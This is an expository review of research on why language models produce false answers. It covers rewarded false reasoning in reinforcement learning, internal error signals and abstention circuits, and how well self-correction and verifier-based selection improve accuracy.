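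### Learning false statements from rewarded reasoning

A model can also learn false statements when its final answer is right. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studies reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a question several times and an algorithm makes the better attempts more probable. Developers often use an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. If that answer is right, the algorithm reinforces the whole attempt, including any false statements in the reasoning.

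Rewarding a correct answer can also reinforce false statements in the reasoning before it. In one illustration, a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" after first placing the mountain in Arizona and then retracting this. Trying and abandoning ideas can help solve a mathematics problem, but when a question only requires recall, the abandoned idea may be a false statement about the world.

Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models on trivia questions and, separately, on questions about stories the models had already studied. GPT-4.1-mini checked statements in the reasoning from attempts that reached the correct answer against the story or web sources, and extracted the false ones. It then turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question, with that statement and three plausible alternatives as the options.

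The researchers put these questions to copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The memorization score is

average recall after training on the attempt − recall just before it

where recall is the percentage of questions on which the model picks its earlier false statement. For comparison, they calculated the same score for false statements that the models had made about questions outside the training set, which earned no reward.

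| Training questions | Rewarded false statements | Unrewarded false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 5.66 | 0.47 |
| Trivia | 4.01 | −0.13 |
| Average | 4.83 | 0.17 |

An increase of 4.83 percentage points means models picked about five more of every hundred false statements than before. The effect on any one statement is small, but 27% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim, so training could reinforce many false claims. The probability of generating the rewarded statements after the original question also rose sharply, which suggests that the effect is not limited to multiple-choice questions.

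Retracting a statement did not help. On the trivia questions, the scores for retracted and unretracted statements differed by at most 0.18 points in every model. The training method compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same question but does not distinguish a claim from its retraction within an attempt.

This comparison may also explain why the effect was strongest for hard questions. When only one of eight attempts is right, the method reinforces it about seven times as strongly as it reinforces each right attempt when seven are right. On a hard trivia question, the one right attempt may contain a lucky guess and several false claims.

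The effect persisted through a second round of training. A common penalty for moving too far from the starting model reduced the effect by only 0.52 points on the story questions.

The unrewarded statements are an imperfect control because they concern different questions. Training on a question about Everest might strengthen all of a model's associations with Everest, whether or not the training rewards a particular statement. False statements from unsuccessful attempts at the same questions would better isolate the effect of the reward.

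Open rubrics would not solve this problem, since they change only the reward for the final answer. Developers could check every sentence of the reasoning, but this takes a lot of resources. Atmakuru and Goyal also warn that penalizing every false statement could discourage models from trying and rejecting ideas, which is part of what makes their reasoning effective in mathematics.

### Does this training also harm recognition?

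Choosing an answer from a list is a form of recognition, so the results suggest that outcome rewards can affect the verifier as well as the generator. But all the options in these questions were meant to be false. A model might come to prefer Arizona over three other wrong locations for Everest and still choose the Himalayas if they were listed, or answer no when asked whether Everest is in Arizona.

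Another version of the test comes closer to measuring whether a model rejects its false statement. The researchers replaced one of the alternatives with "None of the above", making that the correct choice. The models chose it 29.5% of the time on average before training on the attempt and 22.3% afterwards, a fall of 7.23 percentage points (the two averages are calculated from the published results). The rate did not fall consistently for the unrewarded statements, so a general shift away from this option is unlikely to be the cause.

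This is evidence of some harm to recognition, but "None of the above" is a poor measure of a model's ability to reject falsehoods, because even Kadavath and colleagues' largest model chose it too rarely. The test also doesn't show whether the models lost the true fact. The models that Davidson and colleagues trained on changed facts accepted both the old answer and the new one, and a model that has memorized its own false statement might also accept both that statement and the true one.

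A more direct test would be to ask the model in a fresh context, before and after training, whether the false statement is true and whether the corresponding true statement is true. If the model started to accept the false statement after training, its generation-verification gap might shrink, but only because it had become worse at catching its own errors.

### Objections to the incentive account

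Kalai and colleagues argue that no model will be able to answer every question, because some answers can't be found, such as the birthday of someone whose date of birth is not public. However accurate models become, a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining will reward guessing on such questions.

Kalai and colleagues dispute other researchers' claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know". It never confabulates, but it can't do much else. They also cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, which shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. The counterexample therefore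 shows that errors are avoidable, but not that a model as versatile as a chatbot could avoid them all.

Open rubrics also differ from ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use in this respect. Such tests could use penalties suited to each situation and measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, though different harms are hard to quantify. Some useful replies also don't fit the categories of right, wrong and "I don't know". For example, "I would guess 1998" gives the user both an answer and a warning, and scoring it requires a finer scale.

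False answers may also have causes other than incentives. Atmakuru and Goyal cite work suggesting that training on unfamiliar facts can increase hallucination, and other work that attributes the high hallucination rates of reasoning models to instability and randomness in reinforcement learning. These causes could operate even if every benchmark rewarded abstention, and penalizing wrong answers would not fix recall failures.

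Public leaderboards seem to be only part of the explanation, because current models differ widely even though their developers compete on many of the same benchmarks. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to 4%, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra (on the earlier version of the test) and about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1. Developers evidently have considerable freedom to decide how cautious a model should be.

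Scoring has started to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests that make up the company's main ranking of models, so confident errors now lower a model's position there. This change partly follows what Kalai and colleagues proposed, and it will test their account. If their account is right, then as such rankings gain influence, models should abstain more often, mainly on questions they would otherwise have got wrong.

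## What happens inside a model when it answers without knowing?

When a model gives a false answer, its activations often contain signs of the error that a trained classifier can detect, and some internal signals influence whether the model answers or abstains. But many of these signs reflect whether the model has stored information about the subject, so they are much less useful when a false answer comes from a real association, as when a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace.

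### Where probes find signs of an error

A linear probe predicts whether an answer is right by multiplying each of the model's activations by a learned weight and adding up the results. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using ten datasets, including trivia, maths and film reviews.

The results depended on which token the probe read. Earlier probes typically read the last token of the answer or of the question. Orgad and colleagues let the models answer in full sentences, such as one that names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut and then describes the city. The signal was strongest at "Hartford", the part that makes the answer right or wrong. The signal was also strong at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. That earlier signal cannot depend on the particular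 answer, so it probably reflects how likely the model is to get the question right.

The table gives the AUROC of several methods for two of the models. A logit is the score a model computes for a token before converting the scores into probabilities.

| Method | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
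| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

On Llama's trivia answers, the best probe beat the lowest logit by only 0.04, so the model's output probabilities already contained most of the evidence that an answer was wrong. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons do not establish how much activations add to a detector that already combines several output signals.

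The probes also transferred poorly between datasets. A probe trained on one usually beat chance on another but rarely beat the logits, which need no training. This comparison favored the probes, because a probe that ranked right and wrong answers in reverse order counted as a success. Probes transferred better between tasks that require similar skills, such as trivia and questions about film roles. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness and no universal one.

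*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports much higher scores, AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000, for three models of similar size. These scores come from held-out parts of the benchmarks used to train the probes, so they do not measure transfer. Some of the benchmarks also supply ready-made true and false statements, so a probe may learn how the false ones tend to be written.

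Errors that a model repeats also seem to be hard to identify from its internal activations. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to predict the pattern across all 30 from the activations for a single answer. The probes identified questions that produced many different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model mostly repeated one wrong answer.

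When the researchers used a probe to choose among the 30 answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions. In these groups the model was usually wrong but sometimes right, so it had a lot of room to improve. The probe hardly helped where the model was mostly right. Gekhman and colleagues also found only a small gain across all their questions.

### When a familiar name suppresses abstention

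A probe can find information that the model itself never uses. To test whether a signal matters, researchers change the activations and observe what the model does. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this with sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a combination of features from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + constant

Each d is the fixed direction of a feature, and each a is that feature's strength. Most strengths are zero for any given token, which makes it easier to work out what the active features represent.

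Researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active mainly on known entities of all four types, and another mainly on unknown ones. For example, the known-entity feature responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature to "Turquoise Submarine", which does not exist.

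Next, they added a large multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B processed 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every question, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Altering the weights so that the model could no longer use this direction made it decline far fewer questions. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

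Ferrando and colleagues had found these features in the version of the model that had only been pretrained, so post-training seems to have linked an existing familiarity signal to declining to answer. The unknown-entity feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which makes it harder for the model to retrieve facts about the entity.

This signal had little effect on the model's reports about itself. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma 2 2B favoured "yes" even for entities it did not know. Its activations separated known from unknown entities better than its answers did.

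Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which summarizes the paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that makes the model decline to answer is active by default, so the model declines when asked about an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates a known-entity feature, which suppresses the circuit and lets the model answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model consistently made up the claim that he plays chess.

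The same misfire can happen without any intervention. If the model recognizes a name but has stored nothing else about the person, the known-entity feature may still suppress abstention, and the model then confabulates with no warning left to act on. Familiarity with a name is a poor guide to whether the model has stored a particular fact, since it may have stored a lot about an actor but not where the actor first went to school. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

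### The margin between answering and abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that decide between answering and abstaining. They tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion weights on answerable and unanswerable questions from three datasets:

- **KUQ.** The unanswerable questions have no definitive answer.
- **SQuAD 2.0.** The model has to answer from a passage, which does not always contain the answer.
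- **MuSiQue.** The question requires several steps, and the unanswerable version lacks a document needed for one of them.

The researchers divided each model's vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure", and all other tokens. The commit-abstain margin is the difference between two logits:

Δ = z_c − z_a

Here z_c is the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer, and z_a is the highest among those that begin an abstention. A positive margin means the leading answer token is more probable than the leading abstention token. In one unanswerable example the margin was 3.25, which made the answer token about 26 times as probable (e³·²⁵). The sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

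The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. Yet on average, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more. The rate was 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B and 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a failure of control: the model has the relevant information but answers anyway. The error rate alone doesn't establish that. If the margins of the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.811 would mean that a cut-off midway between them misclassifies about 27% of each group. The models also abstained on 32% of the answerable questions in the test set, so they weren't simply too eager to answer.

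Breaking the margin into its parts provides better evidence. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block called an MLP, which processes each token separately. All these components add their outputs to a running total, which determines the logits at the end. If the final rescaling step is held fixed, the margin is a sum of contributions:

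Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

Here v_k is the contribution of component k, and κ is the part of the margin that does not come from any component. If three components contributed +4, +2 and −3 and all other terms were zero, the margin would be 3, and the model would answer even though the component contributing −3 pushed towards abstention.

To find the components that promote commitment or abstention, the researchers gave each component a gate, which scales its output by a factor between 0 and 1, and left the weights unchanged. An algorithm adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. It then continued from those settings in two runs, one with added pressure to open every gate and the other with added pressure to close every gate. A component counts as commitment-promoting if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close,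 and as abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed despite the pressure to open. The two groups form the commit-abstain circuit, which made up 2% to 12% of a model's components.

Components that promoted committing to an answer were more concentrated in earlier layers. The contributions favoured answering through the first 80% of a model's layers, whether it ended up answering an unanswerable question or correctly abstaining. Their total then fell sharply when the model correctly abstained, but when it gave a false answer, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the fall after that was often too small to reverse the decision.

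The researchers' interventions complicate this picture of a late warning. Removing the abstention-promoting components made the models answer more often, as expected, but lowered the margin's AUROC by only 0.03. Removing the commitment-promoting components also made them answer more often, and lowered the AUROC by 0.17. So the components labelled commitment-promoting carried most of the information about which questions were answerable, while the abstention-promoting ones acted more like a general restraint on answering. Strengthening that restraint up to threefold cut false answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

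The labelling method helps explain this. The algorithm closes a gate when the component adds more to the margin on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, so it does not select components that push towards abstention specifically when a question is unanswerable.

Adding the circuit's contributions together evidently discards useful information. The best support for this comes from a small neural network that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the separate contributions. It was right about whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin and about 69% for a similar network that used randomly chosen components outside the circuit. The first network also improved accuracy for every model on two datasets it had not trained on, by 6.9 points on average.

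However, most of the improvement came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Judging by the published accuracy, the share of unanswerable questions the model answered fell only from about 30% to 25%.

None of this directly explains why a model gives a false birthday. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. A model can often recognize an unanswerable question from its wording or from the passage supplied. But "When was Adam Kalai born?" has an answer, and the wording does not indicate whether a given model has stored it.

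### Choosing the first token

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, studied such answers using trivia questions and models with 0.8 billion to 72 billion weights. At the first token of a short answer, where a model often settles on what to say, they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that begin an accepted form of the correct answer.

In one example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens that begin its accepted names had a combined probability of 50.1%, but the most probable of them, "Saint", had only 24.4%. The token "Mos" had 31.2%, so the model began a different answer. The correct answer's probability was split among its names, as it was between "USA" and "U.S. of A." in the study by Holtzman and colleagues.

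Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if correct first tokens had a combined probability of at least 20%. The table shows how common these failures were among each model's errors, and how often the model also began with a token that fits no accepted answer.

| Model | Commitment failures (% of errors) | Commitment failures with a wrong first token (% of errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 16 | 2.9 |
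| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47 | 10.2 |

The last column is the safer estimate of how often a model assigned the correct answer substantial probability and still chose another. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model began with a correct token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability it assigned to "Adam" may have been for "Adam Levine" from the start. Even the last column may be too high, because tokens such as "Saint" and "C" can begin many other answers.

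Among the failures in the last column, the average probability of the wrong first token also rose with model size, from 31% in the smallest Qwen model to 57% in the largest, and from 33% to 49% in the Llama models. In versions that had only been pretrained, it stayed near 30% at all sizes. Yeom and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models commit more strongly to an answer, whether it is right or wrong. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the pretrained versions often started with filler words and chose their answer later.

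In the largest post-trained models, competition between names for the same answer was no longer the main problem. Nearly all of the correct answer's probability was on a single token, and a wrong token was more probable. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% and a wrong one 50% has some information in favour of the right answer, but its error is an ordinary misjudgement.

### Do activations reflect truth or recall?

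A model can also recall something real about a subject and still answer wrongly. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored associations and reveal little about whether the answer is true.

Researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Then they blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. "Chicago" is an example of an associated error, because Obama and the city often appear together in the training text. If a model completes the same sentence about the little-known Brenda Johnston with "Portland", the name probably has little influence on the answer,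 so the error is unassociated.

The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from Llama's correct answers.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

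The answer's probability and the subject's popularity were no better than chance at detecting associated errors, and the probes were only moderately better. Training a model to abstain had the same problem. After training to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions of that kind. But it declined only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly.

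A probe can have a high overall AUROC despite this weakness. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors, so a probe that scored 0.69 on them and 0.93 on the rest would score 0.89 overall. Their share was larger, about 29%, for the most popular subjects, which users may ask about more often.

The study's design made part of this result likely, because Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors by how strongly they depend on the subject's name, and correct recall also depends strongly on it. But they found the same overlap in activations that the definition did not use. The probes may also have been poorly placed, since the last-token probe read the final layer, while Orgad and colleagues often found a stronger signal in middle to later layers. An AUROC of 0.69 is also consistent with the activations carrying some information about truth, so "mainly recall" is a fairer summary than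 "only recall".

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible way to reconcile these findings. Luo and colleagues trained probes on 12 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, then blocked the flow of information from the key words of each question. This changed the probe's prediction for some answers, which they call question-anchored. For the rest, which they call answer-anchored, the prediction hardly changed, even when they removed the whole question.

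Replacing the subject of a question had a similar effect. Changing the state in the question about South Carolina's capital, for example, makes the answer "Columbia" incorrect. The probes' predictions were much more likely to change for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones. Question-anchored answers were also more often correct and tended to concern more popular subjects.

For a well-known subject, a probe may depend on how strongly the question is connected to the answer. A misleading association, such as Obama with Chicago, could also produce a strong connection, and the probe would then miss the error. For an obscure subject, the probe may rely on signs of guessing in the answer. This would explain why probes predict most errors well but associated errors poorly. This explanation is an inference, because Luo and colleagues did not test associated errors separately.

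The answer-anchored signal may not require any stored knowledge of the fact. Naser's classifier could identify many fabricated citations from their text alone, and a probe might use similar clues. Treating the two kinds of answer differently improved detection. For Llama 3 8B on the Natural Questions dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.702 with an ordinary probe to 0.791.

### Why a probe's score is not a belief

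Researchers train a probe on labels that describe the world, but the model may have stored something different or nothing at all. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A researcher will label it false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for judging it true or false. A probe score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the model may be uncertain or the probe may be unable to classify the statement.

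Most probes also can only classify statements as true or false, even those about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third category, "neither", and found a distinct signal for it in 16 open models. This fits the discovery of separate features for unknown entities. So a low truth score doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents a statement as false.

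The signal may come from a different model than the one that wrote the text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detected claims that a source document did not support by reading a second model's activations as it processed the text. The AUROC was between 0.770 and 0.838 for summaries, the hardest type of text in the test. The second model has the source and the finished text, whereas the generator has only the source and what it has written so far. So a probe that works on finished text does not prove that the generator had a usable warning when it chose the false claim.

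Interventions such as those by Ferrando and colleagues are stronger evidence because they show that a feature can change whether the model answers. But most of this research used models with fewer than 15 billion weights, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the main commercial exception, is now old. The effect of size is also hard to predict. Within a model family, larger models' margins generally separated answerable from unanswerable questions better, but commitment failures made up a larger share of these models' errors on trivia.

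## Can a model's own checks improve its answers?

A model's checks improve its answers most when checking is much easier than solving, as in logic puzzles, or when the model can delete what it doubts. When researchers asked models from 2023 to reconsider an answer in the same conversation, accuracy usually fell. Choosing among many answers can help, but only if at least one of them is correct.

### Questioning a draft

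*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* describes a method with four steps, all performed by the same model:

1. The model writes a draft, such as a list of politicians born in New York City.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test it, such as where Hillary Clinton was born.
3. It answers these questions.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a final version.

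In the published example, the draft includes Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. The model then gives their birthplaces as Chicago and Boston, and leaves both names out of the final list.

The verification question is "Where was Clinton born?" rather than "Was Clinton born in New York?", so affirmation bias cannot lead the model to confirm the error. The question may also avoid the reversal curse, because the model has to recall a birthplace from a politician's name instead of politicians' names from a city.

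The researchers compared three ways of answering the check questions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in one pass with the draft in its prompt, so it can repeat the draft's errors. In the two-step version, it answers all the questions in a new prompt that leaves out the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt.

The table shows results for Llama 65B. The easier lists name people of a given profession born in a given city, and the harder ones cover Wikipedia categories such as Mexican animated horror films. Precision is the share of listed items that are correct.

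| Version | Correct items per easier list | False items per easier list | Precision, easier lists | Precision, harder lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% | 12% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% | 15% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% | 21% |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% | 22% |

Hiding the draft helped on both sets. Separating the questions from each other made little further difference, and with only 55 or 56 lists per set, the small differences may be due to chance.

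The method improved the easier lists mainly by shortening them. The two-step version removed 77% of the false names but also 36% of the correct ones, and almost two thirds of the remaining names were wrong. But on questions with several short answers, the factored version also increased the share of correct answers found from 38% to 46%. Factored versions did better than the joint version on biographies too.

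### Reconsidering in the same conversation

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied what they call intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback. The model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems and answers again, with the earlier text still in its context. The table gives percent accuracy for the first answer and for the answers after one and two rounds of review.

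| Model | School maths | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 75.1 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 38.1 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 91.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 79.5 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 → 88.0 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 81.5 → 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 → 43.5 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 37.5 → 36.5 |

Some earlier studies reported large gains, but they used the answer key to stop the revision as soon as the model was right. With that help, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7% on the commonsense questions. However, anyone with the answer key already has the correct answers, and on a multiple-choice test, learning that an answer is wrong eliminates an option.

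Another reported gain came from a poor initial prompt. In a writing task with required content, self-correction had raised a score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first request, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

A fair test must also compare methods that use the same amount of computation. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated maths problems, accuracy was 83.0% after nine responses, but a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

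These results are compatible with the gains from Chain-of-Verification, because the tasks differ. When a model is asked generally to find problems, it has to locate the faulty step in its reasoning, which may be as hard as solving the problem again. The request may also suggest that something is wrong. A specific question, such as where Clinton was born, doesn't require the model to find a faulty step or suggest that there is one.

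Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it matters where an error appears. Tsui inserted the same error into either the user's message or the model's own reply, let the model continue, and calculated a "blind spot":

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when an error is in the user's message but 28% of the time when the same error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average blind spot for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

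Part of this difference may arise because a model has to respond to a user's message but can stop after its own reply. Adding "Wait" after the error, which prompts the model to continue, reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Inserted errors are also easier to catch than a model's natural ones. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as coming from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

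A new session alone may not help a model find many more errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Claude Opus 4.6 looked for 150 errors planted in 30 programs, documents and scripts. It found 27% of them in a new session and 28% when it reviewed the work once in the original session. The new session produced fewer false alarms, but the overall scores did not differ significantly. The new session had an advantage in an earlier analysis, but that advantage came from one of three runs.

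### What has changed with newer models

Reasoning models often check their work before they answer, but these checks seldom change the result. In *First Try Matters* (2025), Kang, Deng and colleagues analysed eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems and counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. Reflection made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer.

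A model that is usually right should usually confirm its answer, so a high rate of confirmation is not a fault in itself. The analysis also leaves out any checks the model makes before its first answer. Training on examples with more reflection did help. Two models scored about 4 points higher when trained on examples with six candidate answers than on examples with one, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

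Asking newer models to reconsider can work well when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on problems including SAT, where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires substituting the values. The table shows percent accuracy before and after revision on SAT and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning.

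| Model | SAT | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 for SAT, 2.5 for the exam) | 97.0 → 100 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

On SAT, revision turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On the exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong, which cancelled most of the benefit. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote among the same number of answers, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation.

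Developers can also train models to check their own work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned to find problems in its own mathematical proofs and earned rewards for fixing them before submitting its answer.

### Picking one of several answers

In best-of-N selection, a model answers a question N times and a verifier picks one of the answers. Suppose one of five answers is correct. The verifier accepts a correct answer 80% of the time (its hit rate) and a false one 20% of the time (its false-alarm rate), judging each answer independently. The system then picks at random among the accepted answers, or among all five if the verifier rejects them all.

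If the verifier accepts the correct answer, the result depends on how many of the four false answers it also accepts.

| False answers accepted | Probability | Chance of picking the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | 1 |
| 1 | 41.0% | 1/2 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1/4 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1/5 |

If the verifier accepts the correct answer, the probability-weighted average chance of picking it is 67.2%. The verifier accepts the correct answer only 80% of the time, which lowers the chance to 53.8%. When it rejects every answer, a random pick is sometimes correct, which adds 1.6 points. The total is about 55%, compared with 20% for a random pick alone. A majority vote would choose a false answer if any two false answers agreed.

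The false-alarm rate has a large effect because false answers outnumber correct ones. With the same hit rate, the system would pick the correct answer 76% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 31% of the time at 50%. At 80%, using the verifier would be no better than picking at random, and at 90% it would be slightly worse.

### A formal measure of improvement

*Mind the Gap* defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy a verifier adds by filtering a generator's answers. This differs from comparing how well a model performs in the two roles. For a generator f and a verifier g, the definition is

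gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

where J is average accuracy. In the general form, the verifier's scores give each answer a weight. In most of the experiments, the weight was 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest. The researchers drew 128 answers to each question and usually had the same model act as generator and verifier.

A model that is already accurate has little room to improve, so they also calculated a relative gap for each question and averaged the results:

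relative gap = (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before)

An improvement from 60% to 70% gives a relative gap of 25%, while one from 90% to 95% gives 50%.

On school maths, the smallest models gained nothing from filtering. When verifiers wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining computation, seemingly by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase, though that amount varied between model families. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

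A model's own checks can improve its answers only if the model is skilled enough to carry them out, even when the checks are simple. On small Sudoku puzzles, which are easy to check, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8%, and filtering its answers with its own checks added 17 percentage points. The same method added almost nothing for the three smaller Qwen-2 models.

On factual questions, filtering added almost nothing, whereas Davidson and colleagues found some recognition when they supplied the false candidates.

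Recognizing falsehoods can make a model's factual text more reliable even when it does not help the model answer more questions. In *Mind the Gap*, filtering raises accuracy on a question only if the model has generated a correct answer to it. But a model checking a list can delete an invented name without having a real one to replace it.

### Checks by other models

Models generally gain more from another model's checks than from their own. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, using a measure they call verifier gain:

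verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − generator's accuracy

If a generator is right 20% of the time and the verifier has the same hit and false-alarm rates as in the worked example, half of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 30 points. This estimates the benefit of drawing new answers until the verifier accepts one. It assumes the generator has some chance of being right on every question. If the generator always gets the same 20% of questions right and the rest wrong, the formula still gives 30 points, but drawing new answers doesn't improve accuracy.

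Verification improved answers least when a model checked its own and most when the verifier came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept false answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Self-verification barely improved the answers of the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1.

This seems to conflict with the growth in *Mind the Gap*, but that study used older models without post-training. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work as they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases are only a rough sign of real checking, because reflection seldom changed an answer in the study by Kang and colleagues.

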